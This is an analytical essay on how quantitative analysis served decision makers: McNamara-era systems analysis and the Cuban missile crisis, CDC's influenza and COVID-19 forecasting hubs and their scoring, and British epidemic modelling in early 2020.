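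Enthoven's office also gave the Secretary choices. Previously the Joint Chiefs had recommended forces without pricing them, and the budget staff had recommended budgets without saying what forces they would buy. The office priced the Chiefs' forces, worked out what the smaller budgets would buy, and added several options in between. The gap between the Chiefs' forces and the budget could be wide. In 1968 the Chiefs agreed on forces that would have cost $110 billion, when the department had asked Congress for close to $80 billion the year before.

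McNamara insisted on seeing every study done in the department. Enthoven had advised against this because he feared the services would pressure their analysts to distort the results, but he later told the LBJ Presidential Library that he was glad McNamara had overruled him. When anyone could inspect the assumptions, it was harder to leave things out. In 1961 the Navy had given McNamara a calculation, based on the list of targets, of how many missile submarines the country needed. The calculation left out the Air Force, which then commanded most of the strategic nuclear weapons.

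The dispute over missile defence is Enthoven's best example of the method. The Army wanted to defend American cities against Soviet missiles. McNamara told Enthoven and the Secretary of the Army to go through their rival calculations together and either agree or write down exactly where they differed. Most of the disagreements turned out to make little difference. Even "preferential defence", a much-discussed plan to give up some cities at the last minute to save others, hardly changed the result.

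Whether the Soviet Union would respond to an American missile defence by adding warheads and decoys did matter, but few people had discussed it. The Army had taken its forecast of Soviet forces from the official intelligence estimates, which seemed reasonable, but those estimates assumed that the United States would not build one. Once the calculations covered cases with and without a Soviet response, they indicated that a response well within Soviet means would make the defence ineffective. McNamara could not learn from them whether the Soviet Union would respond, and Enthoven didn't think anyone could put a meaningful number on the likelihood.

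He credited his office's studies with helping to bring about a larger airlift and sealift, the Army's use of helicopters to move troops, and better protection for nuclear forces. He also thought the office had saved money by stopping weapons that weren't needed or wouldn't work, though he conceded that such savings are hard to measure and that he could not separate the office's influence from everything else that shaped the defence programme. He was praising his own work, and his account can't be checked against a record of the studies' accuracy, because most of the calculations concerned wars that never happened.

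Weapon costs were an exception, since the estimates could eventually be checked against actual spending. Enthoven told a Senate committee that large errors in cost estimates had become much less likely. Within a year, many weapons were costing far more than his office had projected.

### What Kennedy's advisers used in October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile bases under construction in western Cuba (Norris (2012), in *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle*). President Kennedy assembled a group of advisers, later known as ExCom, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. At first almost all of them, including Kennedy, were drawn to an air strike. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, one of his first decisions was to use all the time available and let nobody hurry him. He announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and six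 days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would withdraw the missiles.

The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a collection of declassified documents published in 2012, describes in some detail what the Pentagon supplied during the two weeks of the crisis.

Photographs first revealed the missiles, and on 25 October the Defense Intelligence Agency used new ones to report that work on the sites was continuing. The aircraft, the cameras and the people who could recognise a missile site in an aerial photograph had to be in place before the crisis.

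The military also had contingency plans for air strikes on Cuba (OPLAN 312) and for an invasion (OPLAN 316). On 21 September, before anyone had seen the missiles, Kennedy had asked McNamara to make sure the plans for Cuba were up to date. On 27 October the Joint Chiefs recommended carrying out both plans. Kennedy was by then looking for a diplomatic settlement, but the plans remained available in case diplomacy failed.

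In the missile crisis, Kennedy could use only forces that had already been bought. On 22 October 1962 General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, proposed putting bombers on airborne alert and dispersing the B-47s, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs approved. Eight years earlier, RAND's base study had suggested that the Air Force prepare alternative American airfields for emergencies. This is the closest thing to a direct link between systems analysis and the crisis, though the documents do not establish that the Air Force dispersed its bombers because of RAND. Enthoven's office has a weaker link to the crisis. It had existed for less than two years and was working on forces for several years ahead, so most of what Kennedy had that October came from decisions made under earlier governments.

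Staff officers improvised the rest. On 17 October a group advising the Joint Chiefs reported on how the Soviet Union might respond to military action, including in Berlin, Turkey and Iran. On 25 October McNamara wanted ways to tighten the blockade in time for an ExCom meeting that day, and an admiral and a captain wrote them in three "furious" hours. McNamara's deputy asked for the rules for stopping ships and had them by 7:20 the next morning, but they were the Navy's standard rules, which let local commanders decide when to use force. Kennedy and his advisers then supervised the blockade closely to keep an incident at sea from starting a war. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) treats such organisational routines as one of three ways to explain the American decision, alongside rational calculation and bargaining among senior officials.

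Systems analysts played a small part in the Cuban missile crisis. William Kaufmann, a RAND analyst and Pentagon consultant, wrote a memorandum dated 25 October on how the missiles would affect the nuclear balance if they stayed in Cuba. He estimated that in a successful Soviet attack the United States would lose a further 12% of its missiles and bombers and 20% of its nuclear weapons. Enthoven recalled that during this crisis, as in the earlier Berlin crises, McNamara or his colleagues sometimes asked him for specific calculations about nuclear forces. He said that the White House had never placed him on call in a critical situation, because "I live several years in the future". McNamara also asked Hitch what the crisis had cost. The preliminary answer, at least $165 million, came several months later.

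None of the collection's documents from the crisis came from Enthoven's office. That isn't conclusive, because hundreds of documents in one of the Secretary of Defense's files on Cuba were still classified when the collection was published. Enthoven's own testimony is stronger evidence, because he was proud of his office and had every reason to mention a larger role if it had played one.

The biggest gap was in the intelligence. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy on 2 November that an invasion would cause about 18,500 American casualties in its first ten days if nobody used nuclear weapons. If somebody did, he wrote, there was no experience on which to base an estimate. Soviet forces had nearly 100 tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba that American intelligence had not identified. Taylor had at least stated his assumption, as Enthoven would have wanted, but no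 calculation could show that the assumption was wrong.

### Vietnam and the charge of counting the wrong things

Critics of systems analysis usually cite Vietnam, where McNamara's Pentagon had plenty of numbers and the war went badly. The most notorious number was the "body count", the enemy dead that American commanders reported as a sign of progress. Even an accurate count could mislead, and units under pressure to show progress had reason to exaggerate it. Suppose commanders report 1,000 enemy dead a week while the enemy recruits 800 replacements. The enemy force seems to be shrinking by 200 a week, but if the true number of dead is 750, it is growing by 50.

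Those counts came from the field commands, not from Enthoven's office, which seems to have had little to do with how the United States fought. In his LBJ Presidential Library interview, Enthoven described flying to Hawaii about once a month in 1966 to review a supply question, whether factories were making enough bombs for the war. He said that systems analysis hardly entered into military operations and that he wanted it to. At a White House lunch, probably in 1967, he heard President Johnson describe how his advisers had argued over a pause in the bombing of North Vietnam. Enthoven found the account enlightening, which suggests that he had not been one of those advisers.

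Asked whether systems analysis had ever led the department astray, Enthoven conveniently said no, and that its bad experiences came from too little analysis. His office did not help plan the war, so it was not responsible for the worst mistakes, but that does not prove it would have prevented them. McNamara ran both the war and the reforms, and he could have carried his trust in numbers into areas where Enthoven's staff never worked. The office had also given the government more options, and so more chances to choose badly, by supporting the Army's large-scale use of helicopters, which helped make the American way of fighting in Vietnam possible.

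Critics complained more broadly that systems analysis favours whatever can be counted. Enthoven replied that intangibles can't go into a calculation, but that good calculations free the Secretary to think about them because he no longer has to straighten out the arithmetic. He called analysis the servant of judgment. Quade and Boucher's textbook also claims that systems analysis is useful beyond questions that can be quantified. It has a chapter on drawing on experts when quantitative models are inadequate, and it lists letting a model take the place of the decision maker as a common error.

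Still, a textbook warning doesn't determine how people use the method. The summary of the base study acknowledges that politics might limit where the United States could put its bases. It concludes that there were enough possible locations to guard against this, so the choice could rest on cost and effectiveness. Allies might have disagreed. Overseas bases also reassured them and gave the United States influence, and the cost of a bombing campaign doesn't reflect either benefit. When Wohlstetter was later criticised for a related article, he replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* that he considered the bases indispensable and had written about only one of their functions. That is a fair defence of the article, but it would not help a Secretary of Defense who had no comparable study of the other functions.

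### Analysis years ahead and advice within days

Enthoven told the LBJ Presidential Library that McNamara's systems analysis reforms could draw on at least ten years of research at RAND and similar work elsewhere. He said other departments would need their own research programmes, and a head who wanted the results, before they could copy the reforms. He added that if the armed services had thought the new system belonged only to Hitch and Enthoven, they would have gone around the two men to McNamara.

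That preparation could influence a crisis mainly by shaping the forces the country had when the crisis began. Enthoven explained that the United States kept missiles in submarines and underground silos partly in case a Soviet attack caught its bombers on the ground. Nobody could have added that backup in October 1962. But to choose between an air strike and a blockade, President Kennedy also needed to know what was in Cuba at that moment, what his ships would do if another ship refused to stop, and what Khrushchev would accept. For that he relied on intelligence officers, naval staff and advisers who knew the Soviet leadership.

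Prepared and improvised capacity overlapped. Kaufmann and Enthoven could answer questions about the nuclear balance during the crisis because they had been working on such questions for years. A newcomer could not have done so in the time available. Part of the standing capacity was therefore useful at short notice, when the questions matched what the analysts had already studied.

McNamara sat in ExCom and could have called for any calculation his analysts were able to make, so access was not the obstacle. He and his colleagues asked for a few calculations about nuclear forces. The analysts had no comparable models of a blockade or of Khrushchev's intentions, and two weeks was not long enough to build them.

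## From FluSight to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Influenza returns to the United States every winter, so forecasters can check their forecasts every year. Since 2013 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting competition, now called FluSight. When COVID-19 arrived, CDC improvised the COVID-19 Forecast Hub with a university laboratory that had already worked on FluSight for five years. The Hub, launched in early April 2020, collected and combined forecasts of the new disease from dozens of teams.

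### How FluSight worked

Epidemiologists were forecasting influenza before 2013, but health officials would have struggled to tell whose forecasts to trust. One team might predict when cases would peak in a city while another predicted the national total, and each might measure accuracy differently. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* (Lutz, Huynh and colleagues, 2019) describes most infectious disease forecasts as neither standardised nor validated, and warns that some address outcomes of little use to officials. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) also says that models are hard to compare because they predict different outcomes and use different accuracy measures.

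CDC asked every team to forecast the same quantities from the same data, which came from a network of more than 3,500 clinics and other outpatient providers. In a typical week, about 2,200 of them reported how many of their patients had an influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. CDC converted these counts into a percentage of all visits. Teams could study records going back to 1997.

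Teams forecast the week the season would start, the week it would peak and how high the peak would be. CDC defined the start as the first of at least three consecutive weeks in which the percentage was at or above a baseline. The baseline was the average for non-influenza weeks in the previous three seasons plus two standard deviations. From the second season, teams also forecast the percentage in each of the next four weekly reports. Because reports lagged behind events, the "one week ahead" forecast was for the week that had just ended, and the "four weeks ahead" forecast was for only two weeks into the future.

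Teams submitted forecasts every week from about the end of October to mid-May, for the whole country and for ten regions. Each forecast was a set of probabilities. For example, a team might give a 10% chance that the season would peak in the first week of January, 70% for the second week and 20% for the third.

CDC scored each team by taking the logarithm of the probability the team had given to a range around each true outcome, averaging these logarithms over many forecasts, and converting the average back to a probability. A team that gave the true outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would score √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4. A team that gave 0.5 both times would score 0.5, so overconfidence lowered a team's score. CDC called this score "skill", but unlike the hurricane centre's measure, it did not compare the forecast with a baseline. CDC made that comparison separately, using a forecast based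 on the average of past seasons.

### Results before the pandemic

Nine teams entered the first contest, which CDC judged qualitatively. These are the best scores in the next four seasons, from Lutz and colleagues.

| Season | Teams | Start of season | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 2015–16 | 11 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 2016–17 | 21 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
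| 2017–18 | 22 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

CDC changed the scoring rule before the 2015–16 season, so the first row is not comparable with the others. The later scores also varied widely, partly because some winters are harder to forecast. In 2015–16, the best forecasts for the coming report were excellent, but even the best team gave the true starting week an average probability of only 0.18.

Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group had the best overall score in all four seasons. Ensembles, including a simple average of all submitted forecasts, consistently did better than individual models and forecasts based on past seasons alone. Short-term forecasts were less accurate around the peak of the season, when hospitals are busiest.

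CDC used the forecasts in its public messages and in weekly summaries for its leaders, and discussed them with state and local officials on monthly calls. The forecasts therefore reached decision makers, but Lutz and colleagues had no figures on how officials used them, so there was little evidence that FluSight had changed decisions. In their article, published in December 2019, they warned that accuracy in ordinary seasons might not predict accuracy in a pandemic, but argued that the challenges had created a network of modellers better able to help in one.

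### What the Hub reused

The university laboratory was the Reich Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. According to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's website, the lab had worked closely with CDC on FluSight since 2015. In September 2019 it became one of two CDC-funded Influenza Forecasting Centers of Excellence. When COVID-19 arrived a few months later, the lab's staff therefore knew how to run a forecasting challenge and already had colleagues at CDC.

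Some FluSight teams also submitted COVID-19 models, including those from Carnegie Mellon and Columbia University, whose group had won the first influenza contest. The organisers kept FluSight's weekly schedule and its practice of combining every team's forecasts into an ensemble. CDC put summaries on its website from April 2020, and its director sometimes used the forecasts in public briefings.

The ensemble method needed little adaptation. At first it averaged the submitted forecasts with equal weights. In late July 2020 the organisers switched to the median because it is less sensitive to a single extreme forecast. If five models predict 90, 100, 110, 120 and 900 deaths, the average is 264 but the median is 110.

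### What the Hub had to build

The influenza network's data were of little use to the Hub because they counted patients with symptoms, whereas the Hub wanted forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. Its organisers relied on death counts that Johns Hopkins University began publishing in a standard format in March 2020. The Hub could not steer teams towards a common federal source of hospital data until November.

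The forecast format also changed. FluSight had divided the possible outcomes into narrow ranges and asked for the probability of each. That suits a percentage of clinic visits, which stays within a limited range, but is awkward for weekly deaths, which might be zero in Guam and many thousands nationally. The Hub instead asked for 23 quantiles. A quantile is a value that the outcome should fall at or below with a stated probability, so a 0.9 quantile of 150 deaths means a 90% chance of 150 or fewer.

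*The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the lab filled the gaps. During the first month, lab members downloaded forecasts that teams had published elsewhere and converted them to the new format by hand. From May 2020, teams had to submit their own files. Software checked each file's format and rejected forecasts more than two days old, so that nobody could submit a forecast after seeing the result. Teams also had to choose a licence that set the terms for reusing their forecasts. Every submission carried a public time stamp, so the Hub became an independent record of who had predicted what and when.

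The Hub also had to build its record of accuracy from nothing, because a team's success with influenza might not carry over to COVID-19. It could do this faster than hurricane forecasters can. A team forecasting deaths in 50 states for each of the next four weeks produces 200 forecasts at a time, all of which can be scored within about a month. These are not 200 independent tests, since a new variant can make forecasts wrong in many states at once.

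### The weighted interval score

The Hub's organisers scored quantiles with the weighted interval score. Pairs of quantiles form intervals. The 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, for example, enclose an 80% interval, which should contain the outcome 80% of the time. The score penalises intervals for being wide and for missing the outcome.

For an interval from l to u, let α be the chance that the outcome falls outside it, so that α is 0.2 for an 80% interval. If the outcome is y, the interval score is:

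interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

The distance is zero if y is inside. The weighted interval score combines the scores of K intervals with the error of the median, m:

weighted interval score = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½)

Suppose a team forecasts a median of 100 deaths and an 80% interval of 60 to 150, and 180 people die. The interval is 90 wide and deaths exceeded its upper end by 30, so the interval score is 90 + (2/0.2) × 30, or 390. Multiplying by α/2, which is 0.1 for an 80% interval, gives 39. The median was off by 80, and half of that is 40. With one interval, the weighted interval score is (40 + 39) / 1.5, or 52.7, and lower scores are better.

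If the team had given a wider interval of 40 to 200, it would have scored 37.3. But if only 110 people had died, the wider interval would have scored 14.0 and the narrower one 9.3. Teams therefore do best by stating their real uncertainty. If a forecast gives only a median, its score is the size of its error in deaths, which is easy to interpret.

### How accurate the forecasts of deaths were

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models over the 79 weeks from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The baseline model predicted that deaths would stay at the latest week's level, with a spread based on past weekly changes. Because some models had forecast harder weeks or places than others, they adjusted each model's score for difficulty before dividing it by the baseline's.

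The ensemble's relative error was 0.61, or 39% below the baseline. By the definition used for hurricane forecasts, that is a skill of 39%, but the two baselines are too different for comparing the two skills to mean much. Here is how the ensemble compared with some of the individual models across the 50 states, one to four weeks ahead.

| Model | Relative error | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
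|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| MechBayes, University of Massachusetts | 0.63 | 93% |
| Dean Karlen, a physicist at the University of Victoria | 0.64 | 86% |
| Steve McConnell, of the software firm Construx | 0.74 | 80% |
| Carnegie Mellon | 0.78 | 77% |
| Columbia | 0.92 | 72% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |

A physicist and a software expert forecast COVID-19 better than the two universities that had won the influenza contests. The universities may have used different methods for the two diseases, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that newcomers could improvise a good model and that a strong record on influenza was a poor predictor of who would forecast COVID-19 well.

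The best individual models were nearly as accurate as the ensemble overall, but their rankings varied widely between weeks and states. The ensemble was the only model to beat the baseline in every location, and the only one to rank in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts, but it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. Combining models does not guarantee accuracy, however, and one team's own ensemble had more than three times the baseline's error.

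Forecasts were least accurate when trends changed direction, which is when a hospital manager deciding whether to hire temporary nurses would have most needed them. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the Hub ensemble's 95% prediction intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead.

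The evaluation's 79 weeks included only about four national waves, so it provides little evidence about turning points. Many of its co-authors had built the models or run the Hub, but outsiders can repeat the scoring because the forecasts are public and time-stamped.

### Why CDC withdrew the forecasts of cases

The Hub began collecting forecasts of reported cases in July 2020, and CDC first published the ensemble's case forecasts on 6 August. Officials are more interested in cases than in deaths because cases rise earlier in a wave. Cases are also harder to predict. Forecasters can use recent cases to predict deaths, since many of the people who will die have already tested positive, but no routine public health data give the same early notice of cases.

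*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined 9.7 million of these forecasts. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at the state level, and 11 did so nationally. The ensemble did better than most teams, but in November 2020, as the winter wave began, its 95% intervals contained the reported number of cases less than half the time, even one week ahead. The same happened in later waves.

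Overconfidence was a large part of the problem. When cases were rising or falling quickly, the baseline did better than most teams, even though it always predicted a flat trend, because its prediction intervals were wider. Only three of the 26 models in the analysis allowed for changes in people's behaviour during the forecast period. Forecasts were also worse for small counties than for large ones, which limited their value to local officials.

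An ensemble called LNQ-ens1 was more accurate and better calibrated than the Hub's own ensemble. Its team chose the weights by hand each week and stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Lopez and colleagues could not determine why it performed so well. This was one drawback of relying on volunteers, who could leave at any time and did not have to describe their methods in detail.

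In September 2021 the Hub limited its main ensemble's case forecasts to one week ahead because the longer ones were unreliable. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts on 22 December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread. In its last published set, reported case counts fell outside the 95% prediction intervals in most places at every forecast horizon.

Withdrawing the forecasts just as cases were soaring was embarrassing, but it was better than leaving them up. CDC could justify the decision because the Hub had recorded each forecast and its result. Even with that record, the decision came 13 months after the intervals first failed badly.

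### Did FluSight make the Hub fast?

CDC scientists Borchering, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2024) write in *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States* that the influenza challenges "helped lead to the rapid establishment" of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Kerr and colleagues claim only that experience from FluSight helped inform it. Both groups include people who ran these projects, and neither tested its claim.

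The claim is plausible because CDC already knew the lab and accepted that an ensemble was worth publishing, and the lab already knew how to manage weekly submissions from rival teams. Achieving any of these in the middle of an emergency might have taken months.

Europe, which FluSight did not cover, provides a rough comparison. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control did not set up its own COVID-19 hub until 2021, roughly a year after the American one, even though it could adapt the American Hub's software and data format. The delay suggests that organisation took longer than technology. But Europe's hub had to bring together data and governments from 32 countries, and the agency may simply have had other priorities. Countries evidently did not need FluSight to produce an ensemble, since researchers pooled forecasts for Germany and Poland during the second wave and British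 groups were combining short-term forecasts in 2020.

The teams were probably the easiest part of the Hub to improvise. Researchers and companies began publishing COVID-19 forecasts in March 2020, before anyone organised them, and more than 90 teams eventually contributed to the Hub, compared with 22 in FluSight in 2017–18.

A useful ensemble needs far fewer models. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, combined models from the European hub into ensembles of different sizes, using a year of forecasts for five countries. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first four models, though adding more made the results steadier. Choosing the models that had recently done best gave no particular advantage over using them all. An ensemble can therefore work before anyone knows which of its models are good, unlike the hurricane consensus that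 weights models by their past performance. The American evaluation began with four models, so the Hub may have had enough to be useful almost at once.

FluSight's most valuable contribution to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub was probably its organisers and their relationship with CDC. These may have saved the United States several months, but the evidence is too thin to give a precise figure.

Even so, the Hub started too late to inform the first wave's main decisions. Governors had closed schools and businesses in March, guided by other models. In many places, the Hub's forecasts began after deaths had risen steeply, and its baseline model did not appear until May.

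The Forecast Hub asked teams for unconditional forecasts, meaning their best estimates of what would happen given the policies and behaviour they expected. A governor deciding whether to close schools needs to compare the outcomes of closing them and keeping them open, so these forecasts would not have answered the governors' main question even if the Hub had opened in February. A separate project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, later adapted the Forecast Hub's infrastructure to compare outcomes under different assumptions.

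### Influenza forecasting after COVID-19

The pandemic also damaged the data that FluSight had used. COVID-19 often causes fever and cough, so clinics' reports of influenza-like illness no longer tracked influenza closely. People also changed when and where they sought care. Influenza almost disappeared for a time, probably in part because of masks and distancing, and CDC suspended the challenge. Kerr and colleagues date the suspension to the 2021–22 season, but Borchering and colleagues describe forecasts from that season.

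CDC replaced the clinic data with counts of hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza. It could do so because hospitals had begun reporting these counts during the pandemic, and reporting became mandatory in February 2022. The new measure was less ambiguous but had a much shorter history, which put models that learn from past seasons at a disadvantage.

The 2022–23 flu season started unusually early, and hospital admissions rose quickly. Admissions fell outside the forecasts' prediction intervals more often than expected, and CDC withheld the forecasts from the public until January 2023, when they had become more reliable. After a decade of practice, forecasts were still unreliable when admissions changed rapidly, although CDC was now quicker to notice this and hold them back. CDC also began asking teams for the probability of a large increase or decrease in admissions, which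 is closer to what a hospital needs to know.

In 2022, people who had run several of these hubs began developing the hubverse, a shared set of standards and free software. An organiser starts from a template and fills in a configuration file that specifies what to forecast, how far ahead, for which places and in what format. The software checks the teams' submissions against that file, and other tools combine the forecasts, score them and display them on a website. FluSight has used the hubverse since the 2023–24 season. By late 2025 nearly two dozen hubs were using it, including some run or used by health agencies in Europe, Australia and New Zealand, and California.

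Hubverse should shorten the time it takes to set up the next hub, since nobody will have to convert files by hand or design a new format during an outbreak. Kerr and colleagues, who include its developers, do not measure how much time it saves. The software cannot supply the data that forecasts need. In 2020 the Hub had death counts from the start but no common source of hospital data until November.

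## Epidemic modelling in the first months of COVID-19

The Forecast Hub opened in April 2020, after Britain and much of the United States had locked down. The models behind Britain's lockdown were only partly the panicked guesswork that people often remember, because the modelling teams, their methods and the committee that took their results to government existed before the virus. In the first weeks, though, the teams had too little data on Britain's own epidemic, and nobody had told them what outcome ministers would accept.

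### What was ready in January

Britain had a standing group of epidemic modellers, SPI-M, which advises the government on infectious disease between pandemics. It had written a summary of its modelling in November 2018 (SPI-M, 2018). In an emergency, its operational arm, SPI-M-O, reports to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings together scientific advice for ministers. SAGE first met about the new virus on 22 January 2020 and SPI-M-O on 27 January, both before Britain confirmed its first case.

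Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK*, partly credit SPI-M-O's output to working relationships that many of its members had built over years. Complex models normally take six months to several years to develop, but in 2020 the first results came within days, mostly because teams adapted models they already had.

The largest team was at Imperial College London, where Neil Ferguson had founded a centre for outbreak modelling in 2007. The centre had grown from about 50 people to more than 150. Five of them worked on its first COVID-19 analysis in January, and about 80 staff and students were contributing by mid-March. Its main simulation dated from research on pandemic influenza in 2004–2008. That research had counted infections but not hospital patients or deaths, so the team had to add both in early 2020. Ferguson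 described this work at length to the UK's public inquiry in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023). He was defending his own record, but he relied heavily on dated emails and minutes.

The United States also had experienced academic teams, some of them in a research network funded by the National Institutes of Health. But it had no national centre to commission their work, compare the results and present them to decision makers. The government created one only later.

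### What the modellers advised up to 16 March

The modellers first needed to know how deadly the virus was. Chinese hospitals were missing mild cases, so the death rate among reported cases was far higher than the rate among everyone infected. To correct for this, the Imperial team used results from 12 flights that took foreigners home from Wuhan, on which everyone was tested whether or not they felt ill. From the share who tested positive, the team estimated that about 1% of the city was infected at the peak and that China was detecting only one infection in 19. It then scaled down an estimated 18% fatality rate among detected cases to get a rate of 0.8–0.9% among all infected people.

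On 10 February, Imperial College London published an estimate that about 1% of people infected with the virus would die. Some advisers doubted whether the figure applied to Britain and did not want to depend on one team. SPI-M-O left it out of its statement of 17 February. SAGE proposed 1% as a planning assumption only in the last week of February and finished approving the assumptions on 10 March. Even then, the government called the figure a "reasonable worst case", while Imperial's Neil Ferguson thought it was likely. Later studies of the first wave put the rate between about 0.9% and 1.6%.

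Planning a response to the virus also moved slowly. No British pandemic plan before 2020 had covered holding an epidemic down for months, so modellers first studied how to delay and flatten the peak. On 21 February Ferguson warned Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, that Britain needed a strategy for the first signs of local spread. Whitty did not think such spread was inevitable. On 3 March SAGE considered separate models from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. In both, demand for hospital beds greatly exceeded supply in the worst case, even with restrictions. Two days later SAGE acknowledged that the virus was spreading within Britain but still advised that there were no scientific grounds for giving up containment.

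On 10 March Ferguson asked officials from the prime minister's office whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. He then emailed to ask for a decision from the top if those numbers were unacceptable. The next day SPI-M-O discussed a paper in which his colleague Steven Riley argued openly for stopping the epidemic and projected between 400,000 and 1.7 million deaths otherwise. On 13 March Ferguson asked the health service's representatives at SAGE whether they could cope under any of the plans so far. They said no, by his account for the first time on the record.

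Ferguson admits that before 13 March he did not strongly recommend stopping the epidemic. He doubted that the country could sustain the measures required until a vaccine arrived, and he believed that scientific advisers should not choose policy. Ministers were not ignoring demands from scientists for a lockdown at that stage.

### How Report 9 worked

The Imperial team released its ninth report on COVID-19 on 16 March. The simulation behind it, later named CovidSim, contains an artificial population in which people belong to households, schools and workplaces. At each step, the program calculates every uninfected person's chance of catching the virus from infected people at home, at school or work, or elsewhere, and uses a random draw to determine whether they catch it. Infected people then recover, enter hospital, need intensive care or die, with probabilities that depend on their age. To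 test a policy, the modellers reduce the contacts it would prevent and run the simulation again.

Report 9 compared three courses. With no restrictions and no change in behaviour, about 81% of people would catch the virus, and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. "Mitigation", which meant isolating cases, quarantining their households and shielding the over-70s, would cut peak demand for beds by two-thirds and deaths by half. About 250,000 people would still die in Great Britain, and there would be roughly eight times as many intensive care patients as hospitals could take. "Suppression" meant restrictions strict enough that each infected person would infect fewer than one other, and these might have to continue, at least on and off, for 18 months or more.

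The 510,000 figure was therefore the team's benchmark for measuring the other two courses, not a forecast of what would happen in Britain. The team calculated it assuming that every patient could get hospital treatment, so the real toll of doing nothing would probably have been higher.

Several inputs were guesses. In an earlier paper, the team wrote that "Plausible values have been selected" for policy effects, because only school closure had reliable estimates. Ferguson's own review for the inquiry lists how some other assumptions turned out.

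| Assumption in Report 9 | What later data indicated |
|---|---|
| Each case infects 2.0–2.6 others at first | 2.8–3 |
| 4.4% of infected people need hospital | About 3% |
| An intensive care stay lasts 10 days | Substantially shorter |
| Children catch the virus as easily as adults | Under-14s caught it less easily |
| All severely ill people go to hospital | More than 3,000 died at home in the first wave, and many more in care homes |

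Correcting these errors would not have made mitigation workable. Projected deaths are proportional to the assumed death rate, so a rate of 0.3% instead of 0.9% would cut them from 510,000 to 170,000. Ferguson calculates that mitigation would have overwhelmed hospitals even at the lower rate. The errors mattered more for suppression, because the virus spread faster than assumed and only the strictest package in the report could have been expected to work.

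Publishing the report probably changed little in Britain. On 14 March the government had asked Ferguson for slides comparing mitigation with suppression, and he believes senior ministers saw them the next morning. The government was already moving towards suppression when the report came out.

### What the surveillance data hid

Until late February, Britain tested mainly people who had symptoms and had either travelled to a high-risk country or met a known case. SAGE's minutes for 11 February record eight confirmed cases, all infected abroad. Ferguson objected that the statement was uninformative, because the testing rules could hardly have produced any other result.

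The modellers received their first detailed list of British cases on 6 March. It contained 116 of the 164 cases known at the time, and only eight had no link to travel. The list for 11 March had 16 hospital patients with no travel link. Ferguson used that number to show how incomplete the data were. If 16 had been correct and the number had doubled every three days, about 160 patients would have been in hospital on 21 March, but the first nearly complete hospital returns recorded 2,156.

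That is about 13 times too few. A 13-fold increase takes 3.7 doublings, or 11 days if cases double every three days and 15 days if they double every four. The epidemic was therefore roughly two weeks further along than the data of 11 March implied.

Hospital admissions reflected infections from about nine days earlier, because a person took about five days to develop symptoms and another four to reach hospital. Reports then took up to a week to reach the modellers. Because cases were being missed, Ferguson and John Edmunds, of the London School, tried to estimate infections by working backwards from deaths. At a 1% death rate, one death implies about 100 infections two weeks earlier. If the epidemic had since grown tenfold, that death implied 1,000 current infections, and each death that doctors failed to attribute to COVID-19 left another 1,000 out of the estimate. SAGE based its 10 March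 estimate of as many as 5,000 to 10,000 cases on this method. Ferguson now thinks that estimate was much too low.

The calculation also depended on the doubling time. Tenfold growth in two weeks corresponds to doubling every 4.2 days. The multiplier would have been about 6 if the doubling time had been 5.5 days, and about 25 if it had been 3 days.

The official estimate of the doubling time was too long. On 16 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, said that cases could double every five or six days without drastic action. Ferguson had already estimated 3.8 days from cases reported up to 12 March, and used that figure for the fastest scenario in Report 9. SPI-M-O's statement of 20 March put the doubling time at three to five days. SAGE corrected its estimate in its minutes of 23 March, the day of the lockdown, according to julesandjames (2023), a blog critical of the government's advisers.

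Experts still disagree about how quickly the UK epidemic was doubling in mid-March 2020. Total reported cases rose from 319 on 9 March to 1,543 on 16 March, which implies doubling every 3.1 days. But daily tests had more than doubled, so some of that rise came from increased testing. Newly diagnosed hospital patients rose from 2,836 in the week of 16 March to 9,117 the following week, a doubling time of 4.2 days, though the first restrictions may have slowed that growth. In a later statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson put the doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues favour research that found a doubling time of three days.

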